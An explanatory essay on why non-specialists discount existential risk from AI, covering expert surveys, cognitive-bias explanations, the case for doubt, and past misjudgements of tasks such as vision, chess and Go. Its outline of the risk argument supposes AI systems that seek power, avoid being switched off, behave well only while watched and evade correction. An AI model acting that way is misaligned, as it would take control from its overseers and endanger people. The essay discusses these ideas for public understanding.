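# Why non-specialists discount existential risk from AI, and how they judge what is hard for AI

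## What the claim is and what it means to discount it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction, or will permanently and drastically reduce what humanity can achieve. For decades, the subject mostly interested a small circle of researchers and writers. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that drew over 110 million views, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Most Americans now see some risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to a poll that The Express Tribune covered in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), but few of them rank AI among their top issues. This is puzzling, since a threat to everyone's life would seem to be a top issue for anyone. The explanation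 depends partly on what exactly people are agreeing to when they say they see a risk, and partly on the different things they may mean when they dismiss it.

Most polls ask about extinction risk, the risk that every human dies. Existential risk is broader and also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), describes such a future, in which several social systems each drift away from human influence and the danger comes from how they interact. In the *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts gives a wording that covers both outcomes: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects humanity to survive but be powerless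 would give a high probability in answer to that question and a low one in an extinction poll.

### The argument in outline

The case for the risk exists in many versions. Most of them share five steps.

1. People build AI systems that outdo humans at most of the work that confers power, such as science, engineering, persuasion and strategy.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that differ from ours. Developers train a system on examples and rewards and do not write its goals down line by line, so what it learns to pursue may only resemble what they wanted.
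3. Such a system has an incentive to gain power. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, and a system that is switched off achieves nothing. Specialists call this pattern instrumental convergence.
4. People fail to correct the system. It may behave well while they are watching, or they may see the problem and be unable to stop it, or competition may keep them from trying.
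5. The outcome is irreversible. Humanity is dead or powerless and gets no second attempt.

The steps do not require malice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that human bodies are useful resources and that people depend on many more. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote that an AI which "simply doesn't care about us much either way" was a more probable danger than a malicious one, because it might wipe people out while pursuing something else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reprints both passages.

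The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its five steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. A person who gives every step 80% gets about 33% for the chain, while 55% a step gives about 5% and 30% a step gives about 0.2%. People who differ moderately about each step can therefore end up more than a hundredfold apart on the conclusion. The product also covers only one route to disaster, loss of control. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, uses a list by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that also includes malicious use, competitive races and failures inside organisations.

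Critics who know the argument well tend to reject the fourth step, the failure of correction. They grant that capable systems will exist and that some will misbehave, but they expect people to respond while the damage is still limited. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reasoned this way, expecting smaller disasters to provoke protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of the world's population.

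Others stop at the second step. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls that his main objection in January 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now calls his earlier objections "layer-1 arguments", meaning ones that occur to people at once and already have published answers. The usual answer to this one is that a goal need only be an outcome that a system's behaviour steers toward. A chess program steers toward checkmate whether or not it wants anything.

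### Task difficulty and control difficulty

How plausible the argument looks depends heavily on beliefs about two kinds of difficulty. Task difficulty is how likely an agent is to fail at a task. It can differ between a person and a machine. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers is much harder for a person than for a pocket calculator. Control difficulty is how hard it is to make an AI do what people intend, and to stop it when it does not.

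Someone who has watched a chatbot fail a simple riddle may conclude that no such system could ever run a laboratory or plan a campaign, and so reject the first step of this argument for existential risk. Someone else may find the same chatbot brilliant but see no danger because they believe people could always switch it off. Neither is reasoning badly, since the argument would fail if AI could not do dangerous things or if people could always switch it off easily. It remains an open question whether their beliefs about what is hard or easy are accurate.

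How hard a task is for an AI and how hard that AI is to control need separate evidence. A chess engine beats every human and is easy to control. With more general systems, control may get harder as tasks get easier, because a system that can write software and carry out long plans has more ways around a restriction. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They linked this danger to the automation of AI research. The signatories know the technology firsthand, but their employers profit from a reputation for powerful products.

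The idea that machines could speed up their own development goes back to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of self-improvement from AI that makes certain research tasks easier. Self-improvement requires each round of progress to add to the capacity for the next, and in its strong form this must happen with little human direction. A person can accept that AI already helps with research and still doubt that self-improvement will follow.

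### Four ways of discounting the risk

A person can discount the risk by believing it is impossible, improbable, distant, or real but not a priority. A pollster can rarely tell from one answer which of these the person believes.

Suppose a pollster asks a nurse how worried she is that AI could end human life, and she answers "not very". The pollster records only that answer, but she could have given it for several different reasons. She might think a computer program cannot do such a thing. She might put the chance at one in a thousand and consider that too small to worry about. She might think it quite likely, but 200 years away. Or she might put it at 10% within her children's lifetime and still not worry much, because her rent has just gone up and she can do nothing about AI.

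The difference matters to anyone who hopes to explain or change Dana's answer. If she thinks AI could never cause extinction, she needs an argument for how it could happen. If she thinks extinction is two centuries away, the relevant evidence is about the speed of progress. If she already accepts the risk but has other worries, more evidence of danger may have no effect, and she may instead want to know what she could usefully do.

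Improbability and low priority are especially easy to confuse. Gowers calculates that, with more than eight billion people alive, lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. By that reckoning, Dana's one in a thousand is an enormous risk. She does not have to reason that way, and most people do not choose their worries by multiplying deaths by probabilities. But if she sets the risk aside because one in a thousand is small, she is judging what deserves attention as well as estimating how likely extinction is.

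Asking separate questions can distinguish some of these meanings. Before a public talk at Harvard in March 2026, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience how probable the risk was, how confident they were in that answer, and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. Among the 89 people they could track, the median probability was 40–60% if AI companies went largely unimpeded. Only 17% were very or completely confident in their answer, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the figures apply only to them. The survey is still useful because it shows that a person can give a high probability without being very confident in it.

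Even the question about priority does not measure how respondents rank extinction risk from AI against other political issues. Kestin and Soares took its wording from the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence from 2023 that places the risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Respondents can agree with that sentence without giving any other issue a lower priority, which a ranking would require.

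### Non-specialists, and how far AI researchers disagree

Here, a non-specialist is anyone who does not work on the risks of advanced AI, including accomplished researchers in other fields. Gowers, for example, holds a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, but describes himself as no expert on AI risk. Until recently, his "anxiety of choice" was climate change.

Most machine-learning researchers are also non-specialists in AI risk. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% called it a particular interest. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 and found that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the third step of the argument (Intelligibberish, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, 2026). In Field's sample, the people least familiar with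 such ideas were also the least worried. But AI Impacts, with a far larger sample, found that researchers who had given the subject little or very little thought gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. Both findings may be right, since knowing a technical term is different from having thought about a topic, but together they only weakly support the view that ignorance explains researchers' doubts.

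The newest expert figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts include economists and technologists as well as computer scientists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1% and 10%. The chance of extinction must be lower than these figures, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity could leave more than seven billion people alive.

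A headline about what experts think of "AI catastrophe" is close to meaningless without the threshold, because experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold is lower. The same panel gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe within five years under business as usual. Catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion.

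In a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. People can favour that for reasons other than extinction, however. For researchers' own probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, the best figures are still those AI Impacts collected in 2023. It wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. One question concerned the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9% for an "extremely bad" effect, with human extinction as the example. The same people gave an "extremely good" effect a median of 10% and a mean of 23%, so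 a researcher who sees a real chance of extinction may well be an optimist overall.

The researchers' estimates vary widely, which a median doesn't show. When asked directly about extinction or similar disempowerment, 1,321 of them gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Prominent individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun below 0.01%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at 10–20%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, however, gives Hinton's estimate as 50%.

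Some researchers object to the question itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the outlook of people who expect doom, as Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Few of the answers resembled the extinction story, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. AI Impacts replies to its critics that its invitation did not mention risk and that 15% of the people it contacted took part, against 4% for the London survey. This answers the charge that worried people were especially likely to take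 part, but not Dietterich's objection, since a question that names extinction may prompt respondents to give a number they had never formed before.

The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as the biggest worry. AI Impacts treats the numbers as rough guesses, but good enough to refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. People who ask chatbots the same question will see more agreement than exists among researchers. When Kauk tested 241 language models in November 2026, the middle 90% of them gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%.

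Different kinds of evidence help answer different parts of the question. The history of AI can show which tasks people misjudged, though past surprises do not prove that the next doubt is mistaken. Researchers can isolate a habit of mind in prediction experiments, but usually with questions about much smaller matters than human survival. Polls measure how common attitudes are without explaining them, and people may come up with their reasons after forming the belief. Numerical forecasts allow comparison between groups, but nobody can score a forecast of extinction. Persuasion experiments measure what changes people's minds, whether or not their new views are more accurate. Repeated surveys can track a change in opinion without identifying its cause.

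## Proposed psychological explanations, and the case that doubt is reasonable

Dana, the nurse who told a pollster that she was not very worried, may have weighed the argument about AI and found it weak. Some psychologists and campaigners suspect instead that ordinary habits of mind keep people from taking such an argument seriously. They draw mostly on the study of heuristics and biases, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the early 1970s. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good answer quickly, and a bias is a systematic error that the shortcut produces in some cases.

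The best-known list of relevant biases is in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most prominent people to warn that AI could kill everyone. He assured readers that the experiments he cited were robust, but psychologists have since failed to replicate many classic experiments. In *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, Critch offers a shorter list, drafted in 2018 and limited to effects that had replicated well. He was writing about the people who build AI, so his points need some adapting before they apply to Dana.

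### Avoiding thoughts of death

According to terror management theory, awareness of death causes deep anxiety, and people protect themselves by clinging to their culture's values and to their self-esteem. The psychologist Sheldon Solomon told Scientific American that he and his colleagues ran their first experiment on 22 municipal court judges in Tucson, Arizona, who set bail in a hypothetical prostitution case. Judges who had first written about their own death set an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others. The researchers concluded that thoughts of death had made the judges defend their moral code more fiercely.

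Hundreds of similar studies followed, and most reported an effect, but larger replications have had poor results. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment in which thinking about death made Americans favour a pro-American essay writer over an anti-American one. The laboratories tested more than 2,200 participants and found little or no effect, even where they followed advice from the original researchers. They collected the data around the 2016 presidential election, which at least one of the original researchers considered a bad time to run the study.

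*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports five more failed replications. One experiment is unusually relevant to extinction because 47 participants wrote about all human life suddenly ending. Their later judgements did not differ detectably from those of people who had written about dental pain, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

One part of the theory, that reminders of death bring death to mind, has held up. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, found across 22 laboratories that people who had written about their own death gave more death-related answers in word puzzles. They did not test whether such reminders also make people defensive.

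In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) propose three psychological barriers to explain why warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public. The first is avoidance of death. They expect most people to notice a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it. But this prediction relies on the defensive reaction, the part of the theory that has failed to replicate. The classic experiments also measured how strongly people defended their values, not whether they refused to believe in a danger. Cancer and nuclear war remind people of death too, so the mechanism cannot explain why anyone would discount AI in particular.

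### No remembered example

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. The result may depend on the choice of letters. Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a wider range of letters in German in 1998 and did not find the pattern that availability predicts.

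Studies of risk are more relevant here. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people thought accidents killed as many people as disease did, although disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that people tended to overestimate deaths from causes that newspapers covered heavily. Their errors correlated with the coverage in two newspapers at 0.85 and 0.89.

Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the chance of human extinction because nobody remembers one. He cites research on flood plains, where residents and managers treated the worst flood they had lived through as the worst that could happen. By analogy, someone whose worst experience with AI is that it made up a fact in a school essay may struggle to take much worse harms seriously.

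Availability can also increase concern once people have an example to remember. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches about AI regulation stayed near zero for years, then rose in August 2025 after news coverage of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot.

Another of their three barriers is the lack of a personal reference point. They base it on the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. But this effect concerns memory, and people can remember a claim without believing it. They themselves raise a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected opinion about nuclear war although no viewer had lived through a full one. They answer that many people in 1983 still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is plausible, but if a related experience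 can stand in for the event itself, it is hard to say in advance which dangers lack a reference point.

### Sounding like science fiction

Many people find the idea of AI killing everyone absurd, or too much like a film. No classic experiment has shown that this reaction is a bias. Yudkowsky relates it to anchoring, the tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has just seen. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' member states were African. The median answer was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. Anchoring is among the more reliable effects in psychology, and the first Many Labs project reproduced it in 36 samples in 2014.

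Yudkowsky suspects that films act as anchors too. He notes that journalists writing about AI mention *The Terminator* as if it were a historical case, and calls this generalising from fictional evidence. It is unclear whether such films would make people more or less worried about AI. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, expect someone who has just watched a film about killer robots to think AI more dangerous. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, an essay by a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, predicts the opposite, because in most films the hero wins. A film may also give people the wrong picture of the risk. Someone who rightly thinks an army of metal skeletons is silly may believe they have answered the argument for existential risk, even though it does not involve such an army.

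Rejecting claims that sound absurd is often sensible, since most of them are false, but it has also misled great scientists. When Leo Szilard suggested that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" This example shows that the rule can fail, but not how often, since people remember it only because Fermi turned out to be wrong.

### The number of lives at stake

Scope neglect is the tendency to respond too weakly to the size of a problem. William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird, however many there are. Numbers have some effect when human lives are at stake. In a study of drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the risk of death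 made people willing to pay about four times as much. Critch lists scope neglect among the effects that have reproduced well.

Scope neglect predicts that the death of eight billion people will feel only slightly worse than the death of eight million. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a related question raised by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, because only extinction prevents every future generation. Of the 213 British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 23% agreed with him. The figure was 19% in an American sample and 37% among Oxford students.

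The answers depended on what participants were told about the future. Among British participants, 50% found extinction uniquely bad when reminded that survivors could go on to have a long future, and 77% did when that future was described as wonderful. The majority who disagreed with Parfit were not necessarily neglecting scope. Someone who counts only people alive today will correctly conclude that killing the first 80% adds more deaths than killing the last 20%. Such a person disagrees with Parfit about how much people who do not exist yet matter morally.

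The best evidence about priorities comes from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), which covers extinction from any cause. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. Asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, they gave median answers of 30% and 40% respectively. Another American sample ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Few of these people thought extinction impossible, but they put other issues first even though they saw a substantial risk. The probability estimates may not be robust, since only 3% of participants in an earlier study expected extinction within 100 years.

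If scope neglect caused this ranking, helping people to grasp the scale should change it. Coleman and colleagues tried this in two ways. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but participants gave extinction no more priority over issues such as healthcare. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. Their priorities did not change either, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among those without training. The researchers suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, or that their priorities were already fairly fixed. People may also understand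 the scale but care more about relieving present suffering, or doubt that anyone knows how to reduce the risk.

### Underestimating growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period, and people tend to underestimate how large it will become. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a rapidly rising series of numbers, asked them to continue it, and found that most guessed far too low. This bias is the remaining one of Trippenbach and colleagues' three barriers. They cite later experiments in which even highly educated people who knew about the bias showed it.

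For example, suppose that the longest task an AI can complete takes a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every seven months. After seven months it is two hours. Someone who sees this and expects another hour every seven months will predict that the length after two years will be 1 + 24/7, or about 4.4 hours. Doubling gives 2^(24/7), or about 11 hours. After four years the linear prediction is about 8 hours and the true figure is about 116, so the error grows from a factor of about 2.4 to about 15.

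This bias would mostly lead people to place the danger too far in the future. Trippenbach and colleagues think it also makes *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, feel unrealistic to most readers. But a linear guess is a mistake only if growth stays exponential, and many trends that begin exponentially level off. Trippenbach and colleagues assume that AI will speed up its own development, which a doubter may dispute. They also have not measured whether the people who misjudge growth most are the least worried about AI.

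### Optimism, and other people's calm

Optimism bias is the tendency to believe that bad events are less likely to happen to oneself than to one's peers. In 1980, Neil Weinstein had 258 students compare their own chances of 42 life events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought themselves less likely to experience the bad events. Critch considers the bias well reproduced and points to meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. But Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that ordinary statistical effects could produce much of the pattern even if no one were optimistic.

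The bias is a poor explanation for why people discount extinction risk, because nobody can be safer than their neighbours from something that kills everyone. Critch applies it to developers, who may believe that their own system is safer than a competitor's. To explain Dana's answer, the bias would have to extend to humanity as a whole, but the psychologist Tali Sharot has observed that people who are hopeful about their own lives are often gloomy about their society.

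Dana may instead be taking cues from other people. In one experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in forms. Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported it. Among groups of three ordinary participants, 38% had someone who reported it. When the other two people were actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of participants reported it. Psychologists attribute the silence partly to pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their own alarm while looking to others for a sign of danger, so everyone looks calm. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues, with more than 7,700 participants, confirmed that people help less when others are present but found the effect weaker in dangerous emergencies.

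Yudkowsky thinks people's habit of judging danger by how calm others seem partly explains why so few act on existential risks, and he later argued that there will be no equivalent of a fire alarm for AI. This habit would also mean that people will worry more once they see others worrying. But the calm people in the smoke experiment were actors placed there to mislead, and outside the laboratory calm people sometimes have good reason to be calm. For example, a nervous airline passenger who sees the crew serving coffee during turbulence has evidence that the danger is low.

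### The case that doubt is reasonable

Dana may be responding sensibly to weak evidence rather than showing a bias. She knows that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, as even PauseAI concedes. Anyone who ignored those predictions would have been right every time. People who warn about AI have made bad forecasts too. Yudkowsky once thought he could give a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, but by 2008 he called this "complete gibberish". The forecast may look better now, but he was objecting that he had had no basis for the number.

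A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that people would be less likely to give it if there were no danger. Suppose Dana initially puts the risk at 1%. She thinks there is a 90% chance that prominent people would issue such warnings if the danger were real, and a 60% chance that they would if it were not, because frightening ideas attract clever people and large audiences. Hearing the warnings should then raise her estimate to only about 1.5%.

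A non-specialist cannot simply defer to the experts, because their estimates of existential risk from AI run from below 0.01% to 99.9%. If engineers disagreed that much about whether a bridge would collapse, an outsider could fairly conclude that they had no reliable way to tell.

Dana also has good reason to distrust her own reaction to the argument, which has several steps, uses unfamiliar concepts and concerns machines that do not exist yet. Clever arguments for false conclusions are common, and someone outside a field often cannot find the flaw. Yudkowsky describes meeting a lawyer who had invented his own theory of physics and had apparently never considered that physics might be as hard as law. Dana avoids the lawyer's mistake by not changing her view of humanity's future just because an argument about computer science sounded convincing.

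Finally, some of the people who warn Dana have something to gain. An AI company benefits when people believe its products are very powerful, and campaign groups need members and money. PauseAI ends its account of why people resist the argument by inviting readers to join and donate. This does not make the warnings false, but Dana is cautious about them, as she would be about a drug company's description of a disease.

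### How those who warn can reply

They can answer the point about failed predictions by noting that nobody would be around to record a successful one. If 1,000 planets each had a civilisation with a 10% chance of going extinct in the next century, about 900 civilisations would remain afterwards, and historians on every one of them could truthfully write that no prediction of extinction had ever come true. Historians on perfectly safe planets would write the same thing. PauseAI argues more simply that nobody will be able to see an extinction before it is too late.

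The reply applies only to predictions of total extinction. Survivors could have seen predictions of worldwide famine or the collapse of civilisation come true, so the failure of those predictions still counts against people who make similar ones. The reply also only removes some evidence of safety, and gives Dana no new reason to think that AI is dangerous. To give such a reason, people who warn about AI have to point to what is new about it. Humanity has never shared the planet with machines that outdo it at science and strategy, so its past survival is little evidence that it would survive them.

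Disagreement among experts does not justify a probability near zero. If Dana gives 90% of the weight to experts who say 0.01% and 10% to experts who say 10%, her own estimate should be about 1%. A doubter may object that this rule lets anyone gain influence by naming a high enough probability, and may prefer to give weight only to people with a good forecasting record. That objection is fair, but it supports a low estimate, not the belief that the risk is impossible.

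As for interests, PauseAI answers that many of the people who warn are scientists with nothing to gain, and that AI companies said almost nothing about the risk before May 2023. Companies have since said a great deal, so that second point is now weaker. Interests can also discourage people from acknowledging the risk. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has said that his ego made it hard to accept that his life's work might be dangerous, and that he probably had not wanted to think about it. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to deliver his warning. Dana therefore has reason to be wary of testimony from both sides, which leaves her with arguments that she can't easily check.

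### Why a list of biases cannot decide who is right

The same research could be used to argue that people worry too much about AI. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that such a suspension would follow. The second group gave significantly higher numbers, although the two events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone. A detailed story of an AI takeover may likewise seem more probable because of its details, even though each added detail makes the story less probable.

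People also tend to overestimate the probability that every step in a chain will happen. Seven independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 48% chance of all happening. This bias would make the step-by-step argument for AI risk look too strong. But people underestimate the probability that at least one of several things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 52%. They may therefore underestimate the total risk of extinction from all causes.

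Anchoring could also inflate the numbers. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, an essay on a forum for people interested in effective charity, notes that people normally state probabilities as percentages with few decimal places. Writing a percentage with thirty zeros after the decimal point feels absurd, so people may give an extremely unlikely event far too high a probability. Roy-Stang and Davies add that people tend to believe what they hear repeatedly. That could make them too frightened by headlines about extinction or too reassured by companies that keep calling their products safe.

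Feelings about a technology can also lead people to underestimate or overestimate its risks. Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that people judged a technology less risky after receiving information that made it seem more beneficial, even though the information was not about risk. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may therefore think AI is safer than it is, while someone who dreads losing a job to AI may think it is more dangerous than it is.

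There are so many biases that anyone can find one that fits an opponent, as Yudkowsky himself warns. He cites experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge on gun control and affirmative action, in which politically knowledgeable people were more prone to dismiss evidence against their side because they had more objections at hand. Readers who learn about biases and look for them only in other people become harder to correct. Yudkowsky recommends finding the factual errors in a view before explaining the psychology of those who hold it. For example, people learn how often asteroids hit the Earth by studying astronomy, not by diagnosing those who fear asteroids.

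Direct evidence about AI is also scarce. In 2008 Yudkowsky noted that nobody had yet done experiments specifically on the psychology of existential risk. Schubert and colleagues and Coleman and colleagues have since begun to study it, but they asked about extinction in general. Trippenbach and colleagues argue for their three barriers from the general literature. Their own test of messages compares how much different topics move people, but does not isolate the reason. A better test would measure how strongly each person shows a bias, such as underestimating growth, and check whether the people who show it most also rate the risk from AI lowest. In 2025 Roy-Stang and Davies were still proposing studies to test whether the biases on their list affect judgements about AI as predicted.

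## Tasks that looked easy or hard and turned out otherwise

Dana may be calm because of what she believes AI can do, not because of a bias about risk. But people have often misjudged which tasks would be hard for machines, and experts made some of the worst mistakes.

### Recognising a cup or a bird

In July 1966 the mathematician Seymour Papert gave a group of summer workers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a plan for teaching a computer to see. Under the plan, set out in his memo *The Summer Vision Project* (1966), the computer would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the shape and surface of each region, and then name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. Papert wanted the programs to handle separate balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background in July. In August the group would move on to cigarette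 packets and batteries, and then to tools and cups.

Computers took more than four decades to get good at this. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan dates the breakthrough to 2012 or 2013 in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He points out that researchers had most of the necessary ideas by the 1980s, but the ideas became practical only when researchers began running them on graphics chips, shortly before the breakthrough.

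Papert divided the work among eleven named people and aimed only at "a significant part of a visual system". The popular version of the story exaggerates this, saying that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky asked a couple of undergraduates to solve computer vision over the summer. Papert was still badly wrong to expect a computer to recognise tools and cups by the end of August, though few people in the world knew more about the subject.

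Randall Munroe repeated the popular version in the hover text of "Tasks", a comic he posted on his site xkcd in September 2014. In the comic, a man asks a programmer for an app that checks whether a photo was taken in a national park. She says this will take a few hours. When he also wants the app to check whether the photo shows a bird, she asks for a research team and five years. The joke is that outsiders cannot tell an easy request from a nearly impossible one.

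The programmer's estimate was already out of date. Eleven days earlier, *Identifying birds, butterflies, and wildflowers with a snap* (Nouri, 2014) had described a Twitter account that identified the birds in people's photos. The account used deep learning, in which programmers train a large artificial neural network on many examples. Within a month of the comic, the photo-sharing company Flickr launched a website that answered both of the man's questions (PetaPixel, *Flickr Responds to XKCD Challenge*, 2014).

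Flickr explained that its engineers had already spent about a year on a network that could recognise more than 1,000 kinds of thing. The first layer of such a network detects short lines and corners. Later layers combine these into circles, then into eyes and beaks, then into heads and wings. The last layer produces a list of numbers, which a simple program uses to decide whether the photo shows a bird. The programmer in the comic was right that the job needed a research team, but other teams had done the research by 2024, when the software developer Simon Willison called the bird check "trivially easy" (Willison, 2024).

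### Chess and Go

People usually regarded chess as the most intellectually demanding game, according to the essay *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The world champion Garry Kasparov, by contrast, declared that no computer would ever beat him, but IBM's Deep Blue did a few years later, in 1997, according to Nautilus.

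Deep Blue won mainly by looking ahead through enormous numbers of possible moves. This method seemed useless for the board game Go, because a chess player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position, while a Go player has roughly 250. Looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess (35^4) and about 3.9 billion in Go (250^4), and the gap widens with every further move.

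In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told a reporter that it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. The reporter, in a New York Times article that Deccan Herald reprinted in 2016, described this as the prevailing wisdom. By then, 19 years after Hut's prediction, Google's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Se-dol, one of the world's best players. Hut admitted that he had been "way off".

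He had good reasons for his forecast. He was right that no computer could win at Go just by searching faster, but he did not foresee that another method would work. AlphaGo learned from millions of moves by human players, then improved by playing against itself, so it could concentrate its search on promising moves. Forecasters easily make this mistake because they have to guess at methods that don't exist yet. The programmer in the comic had less excuse, because the new method was already in use.

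### The AI effect

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence. After Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, he told a reporter, "I used to think chess required thought," and said he now realised it did not (The Spokesman-Review).

This is an example of the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. The New York Times reporter did something similar with Go. In 1997 he wrote that beating a human champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing", but in 2016 he wrote that this no longer seemed so true. He quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that AlphaGo could not play even a similar game with different rules, and that it needed millions of examples where a person needs a few.

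Suppose Dana believes that a dangerous AI would need real intelligence, and that playing chess well takes real intelligence. When a machine wins at chess, she can conclude either that machines are more intelligent than she thought or that chess requires less intelligence. If she chooses the second conclusion every time, she can watch machines master Go, essays and mathematics without raising her expectations of AI.

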